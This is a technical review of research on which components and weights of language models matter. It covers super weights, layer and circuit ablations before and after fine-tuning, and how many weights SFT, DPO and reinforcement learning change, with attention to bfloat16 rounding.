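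Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, had already measured the coefficient for single heads and particular kinds of text in a two-layer transformer. Two heads that continue repeated patterns had almost the same value on general text but different values on computer code, and ablation supported the idea that one of them specialised in code-like patterns. Wang and colleagues could not guarantee that their estimates were accurate in transformers, though they had reason to trust the order of the estimates. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling method, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained model. They restricted their own samples to a region where the model's predictions hardly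 changed.

Ji and colleagues studied the task of closing nested brackets of four kinds. Because the task has a known solution, they could work out from interventions alone which components did what. They identified 26 components, which encode the brackets, track the open ones and choose the matching closing bracket. Deleting the directions that tracked open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it around 60%.

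At the end of training, the estimated learning coefficient and ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64. During training, changes in a component's Fisher information (summed over its weights) tracked changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for overall loss, weight scale and training step. Most of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model, since pairing a component's Fisher information with the median ablation effect of all components gave a correlation of 0.50.

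A simpler measure did far better. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's whole output by $1+g$ and computed the curvature of the change in predictions at $g=0$, which amounts to Le Cun and colleagues' curvature term for a whole component instead of a single weight. This measure tracked the ablation effect at 0.98, and at 0.97 for changes between checkpoints. The close agreement is less surprising given that ablation is the same intervention taken to $g=-1$. Still, it shows that the effect of a tiny change in a component's output can predict when removing the component will matter more or less, which was not guaranteed in a network of this size.

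Redundancy also made the summed Fisher measure fail here. The eight heads in the first layer back each other up, so removing them together did far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Changes in the sum of their Fisher scores followed the summed effects of removing each head alone (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

Ji and colleagues divided each change in a component's Fisher information among the weights responsible. The component's own weights accounted for 21%, earlier parts of the network for 35% and later parts for 44%. A component can therefore gain or lose importance between checkpoints mainly because other weights have changed, and the same could happen in fine-tuning.

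The test covers one base model and one artificial task. When Ji and colleagues repeated the final comparison on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation between the learning coefficient and ablation dropped from 0.64 to 0.16. The learning coefficient is therefore a poor substitute for ablating the components on natural text.

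## Do fine-tuned models still depend on the weights and layers that mattered in the base model?

Super weights are single weights whose removal ruins a model's output. They are a good starting point for comparing base and fine-tuned models because there are few enough to remove one by one. The evidence on larger parts of the network comes from removing whole layers and from tracing the attention heads used in one task.

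### Super weights before and after tuning

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, locate super weights by looking for spikes in the activations of the MLP blocks. The output matrix $W$ of an MLP block turns the activity of its neurons, $X$, into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream:

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk},$$

where $i$ is the token, $k$ the neuron and $j$ the entry of the stream. If one neuron is extremely active and also has an unusually large weight to one entry, their product dominates the sum, so $Y_{ij}\approx X_{ik}W_{jk}$. A spike in the inputs gives $k$ and a spike in the outputs gives $j$, which together identify the weight. A single prompt is enough. The researchers then zero that weight and repeat the search until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

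In Llama-7B, the search found one super weight, in layer 2, connecting neuron 7,003 to entry 3,968 of the residual stream. Zeroing it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.11% to 35.14%. Zeroing 7,000 other large weights, including some larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.22%. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six.

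The spike that a super weight creates stays the same size in the residual stream through all later layers. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the spike, the model regained only about 42% of the accuracy it had lost, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without it, the model gives more probability to common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B normally gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the super weight at zero, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%.

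Yu and colleagues also found that the super weights in two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-2-7B-chat, have the same coordinates as in the base models. This is good evidence that tuning leaves super weights in place, but it doesn't show how much the tuned models depend on them. A model could come to depend on a weight more or less than before even if the weight kept its position and its spike.

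*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that zeroing six super weights in an instruction-tuned version of Phi-3-mini raised its perplexity from 9.48 to 3,543. This is direct evidence that a tuned model can depend on super weights, but the paper does not test a base version for comparison.

Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing two weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost no effect, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, whereas zeroing three weights in the base model Llama-3-8B destroyed it. This difference is more likely to come from how they chose the weights than from tuning having removed the Llama model's dependence on its super weights. They chose the weights in the three tuned models by magnitude, but used coordinates found from activation spikes for Llama-3-8B. When they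 zeroed the largest weights in two other base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, that had no effect either.

Models also differ in whether they have such a weak point. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. Removing its most active channel (one entry of the vectors passing through the network) made it repeat itself in loops, but removing the top channel of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly. Tzanakakis and colleagues likewise found that removing the MLP row with the most extreme activations is harmless in some models and catastrophic in others. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel MLP blocks called experts, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that a very small set of experts is pivotal.

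### Training only the critical weights

If a few weights matter so much, fine-tuning might work by adjusting only those. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B using ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25% of answers right. They trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights and froze the rest. In other runs, they also trained the immediate neighbours of each selected weight in its matrix, up to 36,864 weights in total.

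For comparison, they trained randomly chosen weights in the same MLP output matrices, and also used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trained matrices,

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Training relatively few numbers in this way changes every entry of the matrix in a coordinated fashion.

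| What they trained | Numbers trained | OLMo-1B accuracy | OLMo-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Top 100 weights | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Top 4,096 weights | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Top 4,096 weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random weights in MLP output matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
| LoRA on MLP output matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |
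| LoRA on attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% | 77.3% |

Every run that trained the selected weights ended with performance close to chance. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only these weights, the training loss fell but perplexity on held-out text exploded. Training the same number of random weights improved the model, so a shortage of trainable weights cannot explain the failure. The researchers suggest a feedback loop as a plausible cause but have not proved it. In this loop, a large weight produces a large activation, which produces a large gradient and so a large update.

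It is less clear that the failure is specific to super weights. The paper inconsistently describes the trained weights, in one place as those with the largest magnitude and in another as those that cause activation spikes. Most of the weights in the larger sets can't have been super weights in the original sense, because when the researchers ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B, only 58 positions ever produced the largest spikes, nine of them in every sample. The comparison with random weights also comes from a single run of the smaller model.

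The learning rate may have contributed too. All the runs used the AdamW optimiser at a rate of $10^{-4}$, and AdamW changes every weight by a roughly similar amount at each step, however large the gradient. Over roughly 420 steps, a weight could move by about 0.04. The selected weights in OLMo-1B had an average size of 0.206, and they changed by 8% on average and by up to 31%. That is a large change for a weight with an extreme input, so a much lower rate might have done less harm.

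The LoRA results are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Over ten random seeds, LoRA on the attention matrices averaged 62.90% for OLMo-1B and 66.05% for OLMo-7B, and the OLMo-7B average is below that model's score before training. Both averages are still far above the scores from training the selected weights.

The experiment shows that a weight can be critical to a model even if training that weight is a poor way to improve the model. LoRA on the attention matrices improved OLMo-1B without changing the MLP weights, which include the super weights, though it did change the inputs to those weights. So if a critical weight barely changes during fine-tuning, that isn't evidence that the tuned model has stopped using it.

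Subramanian and colleagues also looked for critical positions in the changes that LoRA had made. When they froze the 1,000 positions with the largest changes and trained again, OLMo-1B scored 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing. This shows that other weights can compensate for the frozen ones during training, but not that a model already trained with LoRA could do without its largest changes.

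### Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Super weights affect nearly everything a model writes. The method in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* looks for weights that are critical for a particular task. It gives weight $\theta_i$ the score

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i=-\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_i},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on examples of the task. This is the SNIP score with its sign kept. It measures how the loss responds when a weight changes by a small percentage, since $\theta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial\theta_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $\log|\theta_i|$. To a first approximation, it also predicts how much zeroing the weight will raise the loss.

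The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on coding, school mathematics or commonsense questions, then zeroed the weights with the most extreme scores. In the Llama model, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought performance close to zero on most tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by magnitude or by gradient alone did not consistently have this effect. With 8,000 weights zeroed, Qwen3-4B sometimes repeated the name "Greg" endlessly when asked how Greg and his three siblings should split $20. When a different selection of weights was zeroed, it wrote a fluent solution but divided the money by three.

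Strangely, zeroing the weights with the lowest scores was also destructive. These scores are negative, so the first-order approximation predicts that removing the weights will improve the model. The same thing happened in one version of the two-weight example used earlier to compare importance scores, because the approximation ignores curvature. An extreme WAG score is therefore useful for identifying sensitive weights, but its sign does not reliably predict the effect of ablation.

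Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas super weights are typically in early ones. The two methods therefore pick out largely different weights, so there is no single list of important weights to look for in a tuned model.

The researchers scored each model only after training it on the task, so the critical weights might already have been critical before that training or might have become so during it. Scoring the base model on the same examples and comparing the two rankings would help separate these possibilities.

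### Layers that matter for mathematics

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) makes the kind of comparison for layers that is missing for individual weights. It applies the same ablation to a base model and three tuned versions of it, for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version was instruction-tuned, one was trained with RLVR, and one was *distilled*, meaning trained on the output of a stronger model.

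The researchers removed one layer at a time by zeroing all the weights in its attention and MLP blocks, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. They then tested the model on 1,000 math problems from GSM8K, 500 harder ones from MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions.

Nepal and colleagues found that removing the first layer or two left the models unable to write coherent text. Among the later layers, the same ones mattered most for mathematics in every version of each model: layer 23 in Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing these layers lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%, and the pattern was similar across five levels of difficulty and seven areas of mathematics. For trivia, the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by only 10–30%, and no particular layers stood out.

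The versions did not all receive the same prompts. For example, the Llama base model got plain text, while the instruction-tuned version got its chat template. These differences make it hard to compare the size of the drops between versions, but they strengthen the main result, because the same layers stood out despite them.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes specialised layers for mathematical reasoning, and that later training refines them. Their sample answers suggest that these layers may be needed more for calculation than for reasoning in general, though two examples are too few to be sure. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model still set out a sensible solution to a problem about reading speed, but it calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model set out a similar plan but calculated 20/8 as 4.

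Answer length may also explain part of the contrast with trivia. Suppose removing a layer gives each step of an answer a 15% chance of going wrong. A one-step trivia answer would stay correct 85% of the time, but an eight-step mathematical solution would stay correct only 27% of the time ($0.85^8$). Accuracy would then drop by 15% on trivia and 73% on mathematics, even if the layer were no more specialised for mathematics than for facts.

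In a second analysis, Nepal and colleagues grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their activation vectors, and compared the groups at each layer with those at the first. For mathematics, the groups differed most between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. These ranges include all the critical layers. For trivia, the groups hardly changed. The researchers used only one prompt for each subject and call the analysis exploratory.

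### What a stable layer ranking leaves open

A layer in either of these models contains more than 200 million weights. Knowing that the whole layer is still critical after tuning therefore says little about which weights inside it matter. Imagine a layer that computes

$$z=p\,x+q\,x,$$

with $p=3$ and $q=0$ in the base model, and $p=0$ and $q=3$ in the tuned model. On an input of $x=1$, both models output 3, and removing the layer reduces both outputs to 0. The layer is equally important before and after tuning, although the base model depends entirely on $p$ and the tuned model entirely on $q$.

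Such a complete switch is unlikely in a real network, but this kind of ablation would also miss a partial one. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested nothing smaller than layers and their attention and MLP blocks.

The attention and MLP blocks were tested separately only in the instruction-tuned models. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, removing either block reduced accuracy, and removing both reduced it further. In layer 18 of Llama, removing the MLP block reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention block had little effect. Because the same test was not run on the base models, tuning may have made the models depend more on one block and less on the other.

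A component's importance can also change because of weights elsewhere in the network, as Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. Conversely, a layer's weights could change substantially without changing its place in the ranking.

A stronger test would rank the weights in a critical layer of the base model, using a fixed set of mathematics problems, and then zero the top-ranked weights in the tuned model. If this did much more damage than zeroing the same number of random weights in the same layer, the tuned model would still depend on weights that mattered in the base model. Ranking the weights in the tuned model and zeroing the top-ranked ones in the base model would show whether tuning had also made new weights important.

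### Earlier evidence from circuits

Before Nepal and colleagues removed whole layers, other researchers compared base and tuned models by tracing *circuits*, the sets of components that carry out a particular task. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the".

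To find the circuit, the researchers ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with different boxes and objects. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original one, one path between components at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct object fell. This identified 90 attention heads, of which 72 remained after they dropped those that contributed little. Some heads collect information from the sentence about each box, others determine and pass on the position of the correct object, and the rest retrieve the object from that position.

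Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the output of each of the remaining heads with its average, which removes any information specific to the prompt, and left the MLP blocks intact.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
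| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

The base model's circuit of 72 heads recovered 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88–89% of the accuracy of Goat and FLoat, the two models trained on arithmetic. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. In Goat and FLoat, the circuit alone did better than the entire base model, so training had improved the existing circuit's results. Training had also enlarged the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of these two models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The heads played the same roles as in the base model.

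Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of the heads that fetch the object from each arithmetic-trained model into the base model, on the same prompt. This alone raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Activation patching cannot show whether training changed those heads or something earlier in the network. They suspect that the improvement comes partly from the additional heads and partly from better encoding in the shared ones.

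Testing attention heads is closer to testing individual weights than removing a whole layer is, but each head in Llama-7B still has about two million weights. Because the test keeps all the MLP blocks, it cannot detect a change in which of them matter. The evidence covers one task and three models fine-tuned from one base model, and Prakash and colleagues said they did not know whether the result was typical.

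Small artificial tasks allow a more exact analysis. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used some transformers whose weights they had compiled directly from a program, and others that they had trained on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, the original model counts how often one letter appears in a string, and fine-tuning teaches it to count another. In some of the training data, the second count always exceeds the first by a fixed number $q$. The model can then succeed by computing

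$$\text{new count}=\text{old count}+q.$$

Jain and colleagues call an addition like this a *wrapper* around the original ability. Fine-tuning changed the step that adds $q$, but the new behaviour still needs the weights that count the first letter. They found that wrappers were often confined to a small part of the network, and that removing a few weights or neurons could make a model resume its original task and lose the new one. When an ability seemed to have vanished, brief further training on some of the original data restored it. They also found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

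These experiments show that the weights behind an old ability can survive fine-tuning, but their survival doesn't imply that the new behaviour depends on them. If the tuned model computes the old count and adds $q$, it needs the old weights, but if it only suppresses an old ability, those weights may survive without contributing to the new behaviour.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) later examined the connections between components. It scores each connection by multiplying the average gradient of the loss by a difference in activations, and keeps those above the 95th percentile. After fine-tuning, some connections had entered the circuit and others had left, mainly in the middle layers, while new components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers. This suggests more reorganisation than an old circuit gaining extra heads. However, the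 threshold always keeps about 5% of the connections, so each one that enters displaces another, which may have become only slightly less important relative to the rest. The early layers changed very little, which fits with Yu and colleagues' finding that super weights, most of them in early layers, were at the same positions after tuning.

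## How many weights do supervised and preference training change?

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes most of a model's stored weights, whereas preference alignment and RLVR often leave more than half of them exactly as they were. Several research groups have found this difference, but they disagree about how large the unchanged share is and how much of it comes from rounding the stored numbers.

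### Update sparsity

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after a single stage of training. They measured *update sparsity*, the share of weights that stay the same:

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of weights and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. A high value means that the delta is mostly zeros, not that the tuned model is.

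Their ten main comparisons covered DPO, three similar preference methods (ORPO, KTO and SimPO) and three reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, GRPO and PRIME). Training left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged in these comparisons. In three other comparisons, which tested SFT, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained directly from a base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 86.0% of its weights were still unchanged.

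Mukherjee and colleagues examined two models layer by layer and found that the changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. Only the normalisation layers, which rescale the input to each block, were left almost unchanged.

### Sparse and low-rank changes

It would be natural to assume that a sparse change is also low-rank, like a LoRA update. But sparsity counts entries that are zero, while rank counts independent directions. These two changes to a 4 by 4 matrix show the difference:

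$$\Delta_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0&0\\0&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0\\0&0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$\Delta_A$ leaves 75% of the entries unchanged but has rank 4, the maximum, because no row is a combination of the others. $\Delta_B$ changes every entry but has rank 1, because all its rows are the same. A typical LoRA update resembles $\Delta_B$. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured are more like $\Delta_A$. Their average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in four models.

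A high rank is not very informative, though. If someone changed a random 5% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each row would contain about 205 changes, and the result would almost certainly have full rank. Rank also gives a barely detectable direction the same weight as a dominant one. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, therefore compares each update with random noise, and adds a measure that depends on how strong the directions are:

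$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k s_k^2}{s_1^2},$$

where $s_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03.

Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and counted the singular values of the weight update that were at least a hundredth of the largest. The count was 97% of the maximum possible, compared with 99.6% for noise, so the update looked almost random by this measure. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, because it had a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in thirteen pairs of released models.

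For small updates, rounding could account for much of that tail. In OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than any that simulated rounding errors could produce. The nearly full rank of updates from preference training may therefore be partly due to rounding in the file format.

### Two tolerances

The same file format led to the dispute about sparsity. Developers usually release weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format that has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, neighbouring values are $2^{e-7}$ apart, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored the varying gaps and treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

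Suppose training adds 0.000006 to each of two weights, one near 0.02 and one near 0.001, and the result is then rounded to the nearest bfloat16 value:

| | Weight near 0.02 | Weight near 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbouring values | 0.000122 | 0.0000076 |
| Smallest update that registers (half the gap) | 0.000061 | 0.0000038 |
| Effect of adding 0.000006 | None, it rounds away | Moves to the next value |
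| Verdict of an exact comparison | Unchanged | Changed |
| Verdict with a tolerance of 0.00001 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The same update changes the smaller weight but not the larger one, and the fixed tolerance counts both as unchanged. The tolerance can miss a real change only in weights smaller than about 0.002, because above that size the gaps between adjacent representable values are wider than the tolerance.

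Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\widehat w-w|\le 0.001\cdot\max(|w|,|\widehat w|).$$

Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by more than 0.39%, so two stored weights pass this test only if they are identical. By this standard, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. For weights already in bfloat16, a fixed tolerance can only overstate the unchanged share. Zhu and colleagues say it can also understate that share, but their example uses numbers such as 1024.001, which bfloat16 cannot store.

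The two sets of results mostly come from different models, so we can't tell from the ranges alone how much the tolerance matters. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the tolerance of 0.00001 to some of the checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues had measured, which allows a more direct comparison. They found 70.3% of weights unchanged in DeepCoder-1.5B, compared with 45.5% under the relative test, and 77.4% in DeepScaleR-1.5B, compared with 53.8%.

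Mukherjee and colleagues' own appendix also contains a check. It repeats the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which is close to an exact comparison:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
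| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |

The choice of tolerance hardly affects the DeepSeek figure but changes the Mistral Instruct figure by 30 percentage points. Under the stricter tolerance, 50% to 88% of weights are unchanged across the twelve checkpoints in the appendix. Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning updates only 5% to 30% of the weights is therefore too low for several of their own models. Both research groups' results still show reinforcement learning changing fewer weights than SFT.

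Rounding may also explain why the normalisation layers hardly changed. Their weights usually start at 1, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.004 to 0.008 apart, so an update would have to be hundreds of times larger than the one in the example to change them.

### Updates that rounding hides

Even an exact comparison of released checkpoints detects only changes that survive rounding. During training, developers commonly keep a more precise copy of the weights in *float32*, a 32-bit format. The optimiser updates this copy, and the software rounds it to bfloat16 each time the model runs.

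Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes during RLVR in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients were not zero. The learning rate was 0.000003, and the Adam optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about that amount per step. A weight stored as a value near 0.02 would need about 20 such steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed.

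Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured changes to the float32 and bfloat16 copies of the weights in a model with 30 billion weights. Across five reinforcement learning set-ups, an average step changed more than 99.4% of the float32 weights but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights. The share that changed depended on the format. In one GRPO run, it was 2.4% in float16, which has finer steps than bfloat16 at most weight sizes, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. In four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the bfloat16 weights were unchanged from the first step onwards.

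These figures describe single steps, so they are higher than those for a whole training run. Small updates can accumulate in the float32 copy until they cross a rounding boundary, and different weights cross at different times. Without a float32 copy, any update too small to cross a boundary is lost. Altaf first trained small models with the weights stored only in bfloat16, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. After a switch to float32, no more than 0.001% stayed the same, in runs that included both SFT and DPO.

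Raising either the learning rate or the numerical precision can make weight updates less sparse. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RLVR, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite other researchers who found that storing the weights in float32 removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that float32 updates can change every weight, and that training directly in bfloat16 requires a larger learning rate to compensate for rounding.

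In a PRIME run, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that 72% of the weights were never updated, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% ended up changed. Given the results above, the 72% probably did receive updates, but these were too small to show in bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the small updates must also keep landing in the same places.

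Sparsity still correctly describes which stored weights differ in the released model, because a weight with the same bfloat16 value before and after training is exactly the old weight. It is a poor guide to which weights training pushed towards new values.

### Is the training method responsible?

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning usually vary several things at once. One is the data, because the answers used in SFT usually come from outside the model.

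Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of weights changed depended heavily on the training data. SFT left 91.2% of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's weights unchanged when the model trained on its own answers, filtered for correctness. Alternating repeatedly between generating answers and training on them left 69.4% unchanged. DPO left only about 7% unchanged when the preference data were unlike the model's own output. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had little effect. GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

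The learning rate is another possible cause. Miahi and Belilovsky call it the main factor controlling sparsity in their runs, and say that reinforcement learning typically uses a lower rate than SFT because higher rates make training unstable. Public checkpoints come from different recipes, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

The ranges for the two kinds of training can also overlap. Among the models Wu and colleagues measured, one trained with SFT on mathematics had 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while one trained with reinforcement learning had only 46.5%. The unchanged share also depends on the length of training. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, it fell during training and levelled off at about 80%. But NV-ProRL, which had more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, ended with only 38.4% of its weights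 unchanged, according to Zhu and colleagues' exact test.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training needs the weights that end up unchanged. They trained a model in full and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

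In the DPO experiment, 94.0% of the retrained model's weights matched the fully trained model's to within 0.00001, compared with 90.5% in the PRIME experiment. The retrained models scored at least as well as the fully trained ones on every test. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 40.3% to 41.9% for DPO, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 69.8% to 72.2% for PRIME.

The frozen weights inflate the matching percentages. They match almost automatically, because they keep their starting values in both the retrained model and the fully trained one. If 80% of the weights are frozen and all of them match, a total match of 94% means that 70% of the weights that were retrained match (14 of the remaining 20 percentage points).

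Mukherjee and colleagues add that every weight matched to within 0.0001, but a weight near 0.001 could be 13 bfloat16 values away from its counterpart and still pass that test. The accuracy results are stronger evidence, and they show that training can succeed without visibly changing the other weights.

When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, well above the 37% expected by chance. The other 40% or so did not change in the second run, so a record of which weights changed in one run does not show that only those weights would work.

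Training a small, random subset of the weights can also match full training. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used RLVR to train a random 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried did at least as well as full training, although any two had almost no weights in common. Performance dropped sharply when they trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

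Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that the choice of weights does matter. They ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher information before training, then trained only the highest-ranked ones with reinforcement learning. The top 0.1% recovered 85% of the improvement from full training, and the top 5% recovered 99%. Random sets of the same size recovered much less. The learning rate may partly explain the disagreement with Adewuyi and colleagues, who tuned it for each set size and used a rate 100 times higher for 1% of the weights than for full training. Either way, the weights that change in an ordinary run are only one of many sets that work.

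### Every tensor changes, but only slightly

A count of changed weights ignores how far each one moved. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the distance between base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. For a transformer layer with $K$ weight arrays, or *tensors*, the two measures are

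$$\mathrm{sim}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\langle W_k,W'_k\rangle}{\lVert W_k\rVert\,\lVert W'_k\rVert},\qquad \epsilon=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert W'_k-W_k\rVert}{\lVert W_k\rVert},$$

where $W_k$ is a tensor in the base model and $W'_k$ its counterpart in the tuned one. The first is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and the second is the size of the change relative to the original weights.

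*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (ICML 2026) found that all 291 tensors changed in Llama-3.1-8B and all but two small ones out of 339 changed in Qwen2.5-7B, although its abstract reports that no tensor stayed identical. Most individual weights could still be unchanged, because a tensor with millions of entries counts as changed if a single entry differs. In Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, an average step changed about 95% of the tensors but less than 1% of the weights.

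Despite these changes, the average similarity was above 0.99 in all eight models. A similarity this high still allows a sizeable change. If the change is at right angles to the original weights and $\epsilon$ times as large, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$, so a value of 0.99 corresponds to a change of about 14%. The relative distance separates the models better. It averaged 0.006 in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.156 in Llama-3.2-1B, a 26-fold difference between two "instruction-tuned" models.

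High similarity also shows that ordinary fine-tuning keeps neurons in their original positions, which any weight-by-weight comparison must assume. When Wang shuffled the neurons in one MLP block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which leaves its output the same, the similarity to the tuned block fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Long additional pretraining changes the weights much more. For versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code or mathematics, the similarity to the base model was between 0.53 and 0.75.

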